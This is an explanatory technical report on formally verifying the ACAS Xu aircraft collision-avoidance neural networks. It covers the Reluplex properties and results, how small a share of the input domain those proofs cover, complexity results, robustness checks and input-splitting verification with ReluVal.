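# ACAS Xu: verifying neural networks over a whole input domain, and why this does not carry over to perception networks

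## The collision-avoidance system, its lookup tables and its networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and, when another aircraft comes too close, tells its own aircraft which way to turn. It belongs to the ACAS X family (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), the intended successor to TCAS, the alerting system that large commercial aircraft carry worldwide. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, only gives advice to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu can also advise turns.

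The turning logic is a very large table of numbers. From 2016 on, researchers at Stanford University and two American laboratories compressed that table into neural networks, eventually 45 small ones. The networks then became a test case for programs that prove statements about neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, say the networks have led to a significant body of work in formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with such proofs. They suit this work because each network has only five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), and physics limits all five, so one can hope to prove a statement for every input the network could receive. This is why researchers are often said to have verified ACAS Xu "over its entire operating envelope". Whether they have depends on which system, which networks and which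 set of inputs the claim is about.

### The encounter and the advisory

Seven variables describe an encounter between the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship) and one other aircraft (the intruder):

- ρ, the distance from ownship to intruder, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
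- v_own, the ownship's speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, in seconds
- a_prev, the advisory that the system gave last

The first five inputs describe the encounter as seen from above, and τ accounts for height. The previous advisory is included so that the system does not order a left turn and then immediately a right one. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), meaning no avoiding turn is needed; weak left and weak right, which are turns at 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, which are turns at 3 degrees per second.

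The sources do not agree on what τ is. It is the time to loss of vertical separation in Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that first verified the 45 networks, and in most of the literature since. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, define it as the time to the closest point of approach. These can be far apart. Two drones at the same altitude, one minute from meeting, have no vertical separation left to lose, so τ is 0 seconds by the vertical definition and 60 by the other. For the 45 networks the vertical definition makes better sense, because the horizontal time to closest approach already follows from the other variables. If both aircraft fly straight, it is

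t = −(ρ cos θ · dx + ρ sin θ · dy) / (dx² + dy²), with dx = v_int cos ψ − v_own and dy = v_int sin ψ,

a formula that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, use for another purpose. A separate input for that quantity would add nothing.

### How the table came about, and its size

The numbers in the table come from a Markov decision process, a model in which a situation changes step by step, depending partly on chance and partly on the action chosen, and bad outcomes carry penalties. Here a collision carries a large penalty and a needless alert carries a much smaller one. For every state and every advisory, dynamic programming computes the expected total penalty if the system gives that advisory now and the best ones afterwards.

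All of this happens offline, before any flight. In the air the system finds the table entry nearest to the current state, reads off five costs and issues the advisory with the lowest. (Julian and his co-authors write the same rule with the sign reversed, so that the highest score wins. In the verification literature on the 45 networks the lowest score wins.)

The table stores the costs of all five advisories, not just the best advisory, because the system uses these costs in further calculations. Sensors are imperfect, so the system works with a handful of possible states, each with a weight, and compares the weighted average cost of each advisory across them. It can also combine the costs from several intruders into a single decision. A compressed version of the table must therefore preserve the order of the costs and reproduce their values reasonably well.

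*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid of 41 distances, 39 values for each of the two angles, 12 for each of the two speeds and 10 timings. That gives 89,799,840 states per table, or about 449 million across the five tables, one for each previous advisory. Julian and his co-authors used a smaller grid, with 120 million states including the previous advisory. Its 600 million costs take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. These are evidently different versions of the table, and the 45 networks were trained on the smaller one. If the networks are compared with the larger tables, some of the disagreement may come from the difference between the tables.

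The designers had already cut the smaller table by a factor of 180, from hundreds of gigabytes of raw dynamic-programming output to a little over 2 GB, by dropping states where the costs vary smoothly. A modern computer can easily hold a table that size, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted logic that would run on equipment already in service. Julian and colleagues know of no formal limit for such equipment but think anything under 120 MB would be acceptable. For comparison, Christensen and colleagues cite 512 MB of memory in the latest variants of one manufacturer's flight management computer.

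### From one table to 45 networks

The first attempt to replace the lookup table with a neural network dates from 2016, when Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two compression methods in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. One, which they named origami, folds the table along its symmetries, because an encounter and its mirror image have nearly the same costs once left and right are swapped. The other was a single neural network with seven inputs, five outputs and about 600,000 parameters, which reduced the storage about a thousandfold.

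The usual training method minimises the squared error of the network's predicted costs. This gives accurate costs but not always the right advisory, because in many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly the same cost and a tiny error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore penalised overestimating the cost of the best advisory, or underestimating the cost of any other, more heavily than errors in the opposite direction. The extra weight is four times as great for the best advisory, since every state has one best advisory and four others.

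A single evaluation of the large network took about fifty times as long as a table lookup. This was a serious drawback because the system may have to run hundreds of evaluations in the second between advisories, with up to 30 intruders and several weighted states for each. To reduce the computation time, Julian and colleagues trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of nine τ values (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds) and five previous advisories. Only one of these networks has to run in any given state, and the computation became slightly faster than the original lookup.

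The choice of network fixes τ and the previous advisory, which leaves five inputs. Each network passes these through six hidden layers of 50 units and returns five scores. Julian and colleagues describe layers of 45 units, but the networks that Katz and colleagues verified, and that later studies also use, have 50. Counting weights and biases, each network has 300 hidden units and 13,305 parameters, and the whole set has about 600,000 parameters. At four bytes each, the parameters take up 2.4 MB, consistent with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues report.

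The division was meant to save time, but it probably also made verification feasible. Katz and colleagues describe networks of 300 units as ten times larger than any verified before, and the single large network would have been much harder to verify.

The 45 networks are an early research prototype, as the titles and abstracts of the verification papers make clear. The standardised ACAS Xu does not use them. The American body RTCA issued the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020 as DO-386, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued it as ED-275. The standard describes a system built on tables, and Boniol and colleagues call the certified tables the exact decision logic used in operation. Proofs about the networks therefore apply to a possible replacement for part of the real system.

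### What it means to verify a network

Julian and colleagues tested their networks in 10 million simulated encounters. The final set produced a near mid-air collision with probability 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the lookup table, though it reversed the direction of its turns slightly more often. But a network takes continuous inputs, so simulation always leaves some states untested. Verification tries to check every state at once.

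The hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each takes a weighted sum x of the values from the previous layer and returns max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units return 0, the network's output is a linear function of its input. Verification is difficult because 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ such choices. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

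A toy network illustrates the remaining terms. It has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum, which equals the absolute value of x. An *input box* is the set of inputs defined by a lower and an upper bound on each input variable; here, x runs from −1 to 1. A *property* is a statement that every input in some region produces an output of a given kind. For example, "for every x in the box, the output is at most 0.9" is a property. It is false because the input x = 0.95 produces an output of 0.95. An input that violates a property is called a *counterexample*. Tests at only −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would have missed this one.

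The output is at most 1 throughout the box, but a crude verifier might fail to prove this property. If it bounds each unit separately, it can show only that the output is at most 2, because each unit can reach 1. This method is *sound*, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. It is not *complete*, because a complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

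For ACAS Xu, a property might be that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close ahead and flying towards the ownship. The verifier searches that region of inputs for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. In practice, even a complete method may run out of time and leave the question open. Katz and colleagues prove that their procedure is sound and complete, but note that their implementation cannot strictly guarantee soundness because it rounds numbers, as most fast software does.

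### Three domains under one name

A proof holds for the inputs over which the verifier searched. The *declared domain* of a verification claim is the set of inputs, continuous and discrete, that the claim is stated to cover. The *operating envelope*, by contrast, is the range of real encounters in which the aircraft system must work. Discussions of ACAS Xu use names like these for at least three sets of inputs: the envelope in the standard, the grid of the table, and the input box of the networks.

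The appendix to *Reluplex* lists the bounds of the networks' input box. The figures below for the standard come from Christensen and colleagues' comparison of DO-386 with simpler research systems.

| Variable | Envelope in the standard | Grid of the tables | Input box of the 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | tracking up to 14 nautical miles head-on (about 85,000 ft) | 41 values | 0 to 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) |
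| Angles θ and ψ | full circle | 39 values each | −π to π |
| Ownship speed | 0 to 600 knots (0 to about 1,013 ft/s) | 12 values | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 600 knots | 12 values | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Timing τ | continuous | 10 values | 9 values, one set of networks for each |
| Previous advisory | direction of turn, target track angle, reversals, coordination | 5 values | 5 values |

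The box extends to a distance of 10 nautical miles, but the standard requires the equipment to track a head-on intruder from as far as 14. A proof over the whole box therefore does not cover an intruder at 12 miles. At the highest closing speed in the standard, 1,200 knots, an intruder crosses the four miles outside the box in about twelve seconds. The 14-mile requirement is for surveillance, and a turn may well never be needed that early.

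The speed ranges also differ, and neither contains the other. The box runs from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, or about 59 to 711 knots, while the standard's envelope runs from 0 to 600 knots. A drone flying slower than 59 knots is therefore inside the envelope but outside the box.

Other parts of the envelope would remain outside the box even if the bounds on the five inputs were widened. The standardised system blends vertical with horizontal advisories, directs the aircraft towards a particular track angle, and keeps a record of reversals and of coordination with the other aircraft. The networks handle only five turn advisories and one intruder at a time.

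The grid also differs from the box in that it consists of separate points. When the system uses the table, it rounds every measured state to the nearest grid point, so checking all the grid points covers everything the table can return. A network takes the measured values without rounding, so checking it at the same points doesn't show what it does between them. A proof over a box is therefore more demanding than agreement at 449 million points, at least when both concern the same property.

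The variable τ remains discretized even with the networks. Each network was trained for a single value of τ and does not receive τ as an input, so an encounter with τ at 30 seconds has to go to the network for 20 seconds or the one for 40. A proof for all 45 networks covers intermediate values of τ only in the sense that one of the networks handles them. It does not show that the system picks a suitable one.

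### HCAS and VCAS, the open-source stand-ins

Some studies that people cite for ACAS Xu use HCAS and VCAS rather than the ACAS Xu tables or the 45 networks. HCAS is a horizontal collision-avoidance system and VCAS a vertical one, and Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford released both as open-source research models. Early prototypes of ACAS Xu inspired HCAS, and early prototypes of ACAS Xa inspired VCAS. HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than the systems they stand in for.

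HCAS keeps the five turn advisories but fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s, which leaves three inputs: the distance, up to 56,000 ft, and the two angles. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight timings and five previous advisories, and each network's table has 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 points. The inputs to VCAS are the intruder's relative altitude (up to 8,000 ft above or below), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (up to 100 ft/s either way) and the time to closest approach (0 to 40 seconds). VCAS has nine advisories, all vertical, and nine networks, each with a table of just over 4 million points. In both systems τ is the time to closest approach, which may be why some accounts of ACAS Xu define it that way.

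Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid over the full envelope of ACAS Xu, at a spacing like that of HCAS, would need about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. Much of the gap arises because HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 118 knots. A proof that covers every HCAS input therefore applies only to encounters in which both aircraft fly at that speed.

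## The ten properties checked in 2017 and how much of the domain they cover

In 2017, Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, each for a particular region of encounters, and used a new program called Reluplex to check 171 pairs of a property and a network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. Most of the regions are very small, and Reluplex ran out of time on the largest one.

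### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies both the region's bounds and the negation of the required output, for instance "COC has the lowest score".

Apart from its ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, handles those well: it starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break some bounds, then moves one variable at a time back into its range and adjusts the others to match. Reluplex extends this method to ReLUs:

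1. It replaces each ReLU with a pair of variables, one for the weighted sum that enters the unit and one for the value that leaves it. A separate list records that the second must equal max(0, first).
2. It sets every variable to 0 and uses simplex steps to bring all of them within their bounds. During these steps a pair may break its ReLU relation.
3. It then picks a pair that breaks the relation and repairs it by changing one of the two values. If the repair pushes other variables out of bounds, the program goes back to step 2.
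4. Once the same pair has needed five repairs, the program splits the search in two. In one branch the incoming sum is at least 0 and the unit passes it on unchanged; in the other it is at most 0 and the unit returns 0. Either way the relation becomes linear.
5. The search ends with a counterexample if all bounds and relations hold at once, and with a proof if every branch runs into a contradiction.

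The toy network described earlier, with output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), is also the example in the paper. Suppose we ask whether some x from 0 to 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Call the first unit's incoming sum p and its outgoing value P, and the second unit's q and Q. The equations are p = x, q = −x and y = P + Q, and everything starts at 0. The output is too low, so the program raises both y and P to 0.5, which keeps y = P + Q true. All bounds and equations now hold, but P is 0.5 while max(0, p) is still 0. The program repairs this by raising p to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 and q to −0.5. Since max(0, −0.5) is 0, Q is already correct, and the search has found x = 0.5 without any splits.

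A proof usually requires splitting the problem into cases. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and we want to know whether the output can reach 1.1. The earlier crude bound of 2 does not rule this out, but splitting on the first unit does. If x is at least 0, the second unit returns 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit returns 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The output therefore cannot reach 1.1.

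For an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex avoids most of the 2³⁰⁰ possible branches by tightening the bounds on its variables as it goes. Once the bounds rule out a negative or a positive incoming sum for a unit, that unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. In the tests of the ten properties, the deepest nesting of splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property. Even so, the proofs of property 1 took 1.5 million splits.

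Reluplex was also compared with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two general-purpose logic solvers answered none, and two others answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison tested how well the programs find an input that satisfies a query, not how well they prove that none exists.

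### What NP-completeness implies

In the worst case Reluplex still takes exponential time. Katz and colleagues argued that this is hard to avoid by turning a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three statements be true, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

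1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three q's is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up n clauses can output n exactly when the list has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to exclude values between 0 and 1, but the component meant to do this let all of them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also supplied a missing argument that a counterexample, if one exists, never takes too many digits to write down. The result therefore stands, and they showed that it holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

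NP-completeness describes the hardest networks anyone could construct, and it does not imply that the 45 ACAS Xu networks are among them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network, even if a little random noise is first added to each network's parameters. The difficulty therefore does not always depend on finely tuned weights, but Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

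Verification can be hard even when a network has few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of regions is at most of the order of n^(hd), for d inputs and h hidden layers of n units. For an ACAS Xu network this gives 50^(6×5) = 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far less than 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰), but still far too many to check one by one. The paper also proves, under another standard assumption, that no method does essentially better than checking them all in the worst case. Reluplex succeeded where it did because the bounds showed that most units were always active or always inactive in the regions it searched, which no theorem guaranteed.

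*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a verifier can avoid exponential time by giving up completeness and solving a cruder version of the problem in polynomial time. The results above assume exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer have shown that one version of the problem with finite-precision numbers is PSPACE-complete. Most theorists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder still.

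### The properties and the results

The table below uses the same units as before, and the network still advises the action with the lowest score. Angles are measured counter-clockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. An input that a row does not mention may take any value in the input box.

| Property | Region | Required output | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
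| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 | all 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 h for the proofs |
| 2 | same as property 1 | COC does not have the highest score | 36 (previous advisory a turn) | 1 proved, 35 violated | 8 min for the proof, 23 h for the violations |
| 3 | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | not COC | 42 (all but previous COC with τ = 60, 80 or 100) | 42 proved | 7.8 h |
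| 4 | ρ 1,500 to 1,800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int 700 to 800 | not COC | same 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 h |
| 5 | ρ 250 to 400; θ 0.2 to 0.4; ψ −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100 to 400; v_int 0 to 400 | strong right | previous COC, τ = 0 | proved | 5.4 h |
| 6 | ρ 12,000 to 62,000; θ at least 0.7 to either side; ψ −π to −π + 0.005 | COC | previous COC, τ = 0 | proved | 50 h |
| 7 | the whole box | no strong turn | previous COC, τ = 100 | timeout | not given |
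| 8 | θ −π to −0.75π; ψ −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds ≥ 600 | COC or weak left | previous weak left, τ = 100 | violated | 11 h |
| 9 | ρ 2,000 to 7,000; θ −0.4 to −0.14; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 100 to 150; v_int 0 to 150 | strong left | previous weak right, τ = 5 | proved | 28 h |
| 10 | ρ ≥ 36,000; θ ≥ 0.7; ψ −π to −π + 0.01; v_own ≥ 900; v_int ≥ 600 | COC | previous strong left, τ = 20 | proved | 5.5 h |

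The descriptions in words are often much broader than the regions the proofs cover. Katz and colleagues describe property 6 as "If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC", but the proof covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite to the ownship's. It excludes intruders at the same distance that cross from the side. The proof of property 10 also excludes such intruders, although its description mentions only "a far away intruder".

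Property 1 accounts for 41 of the 130 proofs. It sets an upper limit on the COC score, but that alone does not determine the advisory, which depends on how the five scores compare. At least 31 of the 35 networks that violate property 2 satisfy property 1, so somewhere in the region their COC score is below 1,500 and still the worst of the five.

Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable. They explain that the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The previous advisory was a turn for all 36 networks in this test. In a violation, however, every other advisory scores better than COC, including a strong turn in the opposite direction, and the bias explains this only for the current turn. Katz and colleagues also made their judgement after seeing the results,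 which suggests that the property was a guess at correct behaviour rather than a requirement.

*Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* treats the violation of property 8 as a real fault. The property covers a region where the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Reluplex found an input there for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

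Property 7 is the only one that covers a whole input box, and it applies to one of the 45 networks. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on this property to the large domain and the particular network. Later verifiers applied other methods to it.

### The share of the input box

This report calculated the share of the input box that each region fills from the bounds given by Katz and colleagues, who do not state the shares themselves. Each share is the product of five fractions, one for each input, found by dividing the width of the region by the width of the box. For property 1, the fractions are (60,760 − 55,947.691) / 60,760 = 0.0792 for the distance, 55 / 1,100 = 0.05 for the ownship's speed and 60 / 1,200 = 0.05 for the intruder's speed. Both angles are unrestricted, so their fractions are 1. The product is 0.000198, or about 0.02%.

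| Property | ρ | θ | ψ | v_own | v_int | Share of one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.0792 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.00494 | 0.0191 | 0.00662 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0000025% |
| 4 | 0.00494 | 0.0191 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.0833 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.00247 | 0.0318 | 0.000796 | 0.273 | 0.333 | 0.00000057% |
| 6 | 0.803 | 0.777 | 0.000796 | 1 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0318 | 0.545 | 0.5 | 0.11% |
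| 9 | 0.0823 | 0.0414 | 0.00159 | 0.0455 | 0.125 | 0.0000031% |
| 10 | 0.408 | 0.389 | 0.00159 | 0.273 | 0.5 | 0.0034% |

Property 6 extends to 62,000 feet, past the edge of the box, so the calculation stops at 60,760 feet. Property 4 fixes ψ at 0, so its region has no volume and excludes any intruder whose heading differs from the ownship's by even a thousandth of a radian.

Together, the 130 proofs cover about 0.02% of the combined volume of the 45 boxes. Nearly all of that comes from property 1. The proofs that restrict which advisory a network gives cover about 0.0012%. Property 7 covers one full box, which is 1/45 of the combined volume, so proving it would have raised the total to a little over 2%.

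Volume is a rough measure because it gives every foot of distance the same weight, while real encounters are not spread evenly over the box. Measuring by ground area instead of distance raises property 1's share to about 0.04% and lowers property 3's by a factor of 18. These regions would not make up most of the domain under any reasonable measure.

The coverage looks worse when measured against the envelope in the standard, which has a top speed of 600 knots. Properties 1 and 2 apply only at ownship speeds of at least 1,145 ft/s (678 knots), so their whole region lies outside the envelope, and all 41 proofs of property 1 apply only there. For property 3, only about 3% of the region has both aircraft below 600 knots.

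The size of a region also doesn't reliably predict how hard the proof will be. Property 10 covers over a thousand times as much volume as property 9, yet Reluplex proved it in a fifth of the time. The difficulty probably depends more on how many ReLU units the bounds fail to fix as active or inactive, and on how close the network comes to violating the property.

### Why small regions matter, and what they leave open

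A tiny region can contain encounters in which a wrong advisory would be fatal. In property 4, the ownship is overtaking a slower aircraft straight ahead and would reach it in three to nine seconds. If the network output "clear of conflict" anywhere in that region, the error would be serious however rare the encounter. Random testing is unlikely to find such errors. Ten million points drawn uniformly at random from the box would most likely all miss the region of property 3, and would almost certainly all miss the slice of property 4.

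Still, passing such a test may not mean much for safety. The aircraft in property 3 are at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship at most about 22 feet sideways, so an advisory that first appears at that range comes too late to help. The property is better understood as a check for gross errors. Whether the system warns early enough depends on the whole encounter.

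The properties also leave most of the networks' behaviour unconstrained. Forty of the 45 networks had to meet only properties 1 to 4, and some of those did not have to meet all four. A network could satisfy all four everywhere by ignoring its inputs and always giving strong right a score of 0, COC 100 and the other three advisories 200, because its COC score would be below 1,500 and never the highest or lowest. It would advise a strong right turn in every encounter, even with an intruder ten miles behind.

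Ruling out such a network requires specifying the correct advisory for every part of the box, which the ten properties together do not do. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a companion paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), calls obtaining a specification a key challenge in verification. For ACAS Xu, the lookup tables are an obvious candidate because the networks were meant to reproduce them, but researchers later had to check whether the tables themselves satisfy the same properties.

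### Robustness around single points

Another option when there is no specification is to test a property that any sensible network should have, such as that small changes to the input do not change the output much. *Local robustness* applies this to one input at a time and does not require anyone to specify the correct advisory. A network is robust at a point x within radius δ if it gives the same advisory for every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate.

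Katz and colleagues tested one network around five arbitrary points, using radii of 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. At three of the points, the advisory stayed the same even at the largest radius. At the other two, it stayed the same up to 0.025 but changed somewhere within 0.05. A change is not necessarily an error, because every network must switch advisories somewhere and the point may lie near such a boundary.

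The running time rose steeply with the radius. For one input point, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. The same radius applies to inputs in feet and in radians, so it presumably refers to rescaled inputs. If each input's range has length 1 after rescaling, a radius of 0.1 covers at most 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the box. That is more than most of the ten properties cover, but the proof took hours for one point in one network, and the result does not carry over to unchecked points.

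*Global robustness* would remove that limit. As Katz and colleagues define it, a network is globally robust over a domain D if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ in D,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ implies |C(x₁, ℓ) − C(x₂, ℓ)| < ε for every advisory ℓ,

where C(x, ℓ) is the network's score for advisory ℓ at input x. The definition allows the advisory to change at a boundary, provided that no score jumps. It can cover a whole input box in one query, which none of the local tests can do.

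Global robustness is much harder to prove than local robustness. Both inputs can vary, so the verifier needs two copies of the network, which for ACAS Xu means 600 ReLUs instead of 300. Because the inputs range over a large domain, the bounds determine whether a ReLU is active or inactive in fewer cases, and the verifier has to split more often. Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred units but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

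As a compromise, Katz and colleagues proposed keeping one point fixed and limiting the change in the scores. They tried this at five points of one ACAS Xu network, with a radius of 0.018 and limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Three points passed at every limit, one passed at 0.02 and 0.03, and one passed only at 0.03. That last proof took more than ten hours on one machine and about two and a half hours on five machines. They noted that separate machines can also check different parts of a large domain, but in 2017 they had not done this for a whole ACAS Xu input box.

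## Proving a property by splitting the input box

Reluplex splits a problem into cases according to whether each hidden unit is active, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units. The network has only five inputs, so a verifier can instead cut the input box into smaller boxes and check the property on each, which is called *input splitting*. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier based on input splitting, and applied it to the ten properties from 2017.

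### A network with two inputs

The paper explains the method with a made-up network. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, from 4 to 6, and the intruder's approach angle y, from 1 to 5. Two hidden ReLUs compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20.

ReluVal starts with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The first unit ranges from 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 to 2·6 + 3·5 = 27, and the second from 5 to 11. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output then lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22, a range too wide to prove the property.

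No input actually produces 22. The first unit reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while the second falls to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic overlooks this because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. Cutting the range of y at 3 reduces the error:

| Box | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole box | 11 to 27 | 5 to 11 | 0 to 22 |
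| y from 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 |
| y from 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 |

The output is at most 16 on one piece and at most 20 on the other, so it is at most 20 on the whole box.

A second technique, symbolic intervals, gives a tighter output range here without splitting the input box. ReluVal carries formulas through the network and substitutes the input ranges only at the end. The output becomes (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, whose exact range is 6 to 16.

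If a ReLU's incoming sum is never negative on the box, ReluVal keeps the sum's formula, and if the sum is never positive, it replaces the formula with 0. If the sum can have either sign, ReluVal sets the lower bound to 0 and usually replaces the upper formula with its largest value, so the upper bound no longer depends on the inputs. For the earlier toy network, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with x from −1 to 1, this gives a symbolic upper bound of 2, no better than the crude one. If the box is split at x = 0, neither ReLU's incoming sum changes sign within either half, and the bound falls to the true maximum of 1.

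### Why the pieces add up, and how many there are

Every point of the original box lies in at least one piece, and neighbouring pieces share their boundary. The interval calculation bounds the output at every point of a piece, so a property proved on every piece holds on the whole box. One counterexample in any piece refutes the property for the whole box. The verifier can use a different method or computer for each piece without weakening the conclusion.

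Smaller pieces also give tighter bounds. Wang and colleagues use a standard theorem of interval analysis to show that cutting each input's range into N equal parts gives

error ≤ 2L · w / N.

The error is the width of the computed output range minus the width of the true output range, and w is the width of the input box along its widest side. L is a constant for the network such that the computed output range of any smaller box is at most L times as wide as that box. Such a constant exists for every ReLU network with finitely many layers.

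In the two-input example, the width of the computed range is three times the width of x plus four times the width of y, so we can take L = 7. With w = 4, the theorem bounds the error by 56/N. The actual error is 12/N, which is 22 − 10 = 12 for the whole box (N = 1) and 6 when each input's range is halved (N = 2). Reducing the error to 0.1 requires N = 120.

That means 120 parts for each of two inputs, or 14,400 boxes. With d inputs the number of boxes is N to the power d. (The formula printed in the paper joins only N boxes, pairing the first part of each input with the first part of every other, and so on. Those boxes lie along a diagonal and do not cover the whole input box when d is more than 1.) For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, the numbers are:

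| Parts per input, N | Boxes, N⁵ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000,000,000 |

Halving the guaranteed error multiplies the number of boxes by 32. At a thousandth of a second per box, checking all the boxes in the last row would take almost four months on one processor, which is slow but possible. A camera image has thousands of inputs, so even N = 2 gives too many boxes to check.

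### Choosing where to cut

A uniform grid wastes most of its boxes on regions where a coarse bound would have been enough. ReluVal cuts only where it has to:

1. It computes symbolic bounds on the output for the current box. If they satisfy the property, this box is finished.
2. Otherwise it runs the network on a sample point, by default the middle of the box. If the output there violates the property, it has found a counterexample.
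3. Otherwise it cuts the box in half across one input and treats both halves in the same way.
4. If it reaches a preset limit without an answer, it reports a timeout.

The choice of input in step 3 matters a great deal. In the example, cutting x at 5 instead of y at 3 gives output ranges of 1 to 20 and 2 to 21, and the property remains unproved.

ReluVal makes this choice by estimating how strongly each input affects the output. It works backwards through the network to bound the derivative of the output with respect to each input. A unit that is always active has slope 1, a unit that is always inactive has slope 0, and an undecided unit has a slope anywhere from 0 to 1. ReluVal multiplies the largest possible size of each derivative by the width of that input's range and cuts the input with the largest product. For the output x + 2y, the products are 1 × 2 = 2 for x and 2 × 4 = 8 for y,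 so it cuts y.

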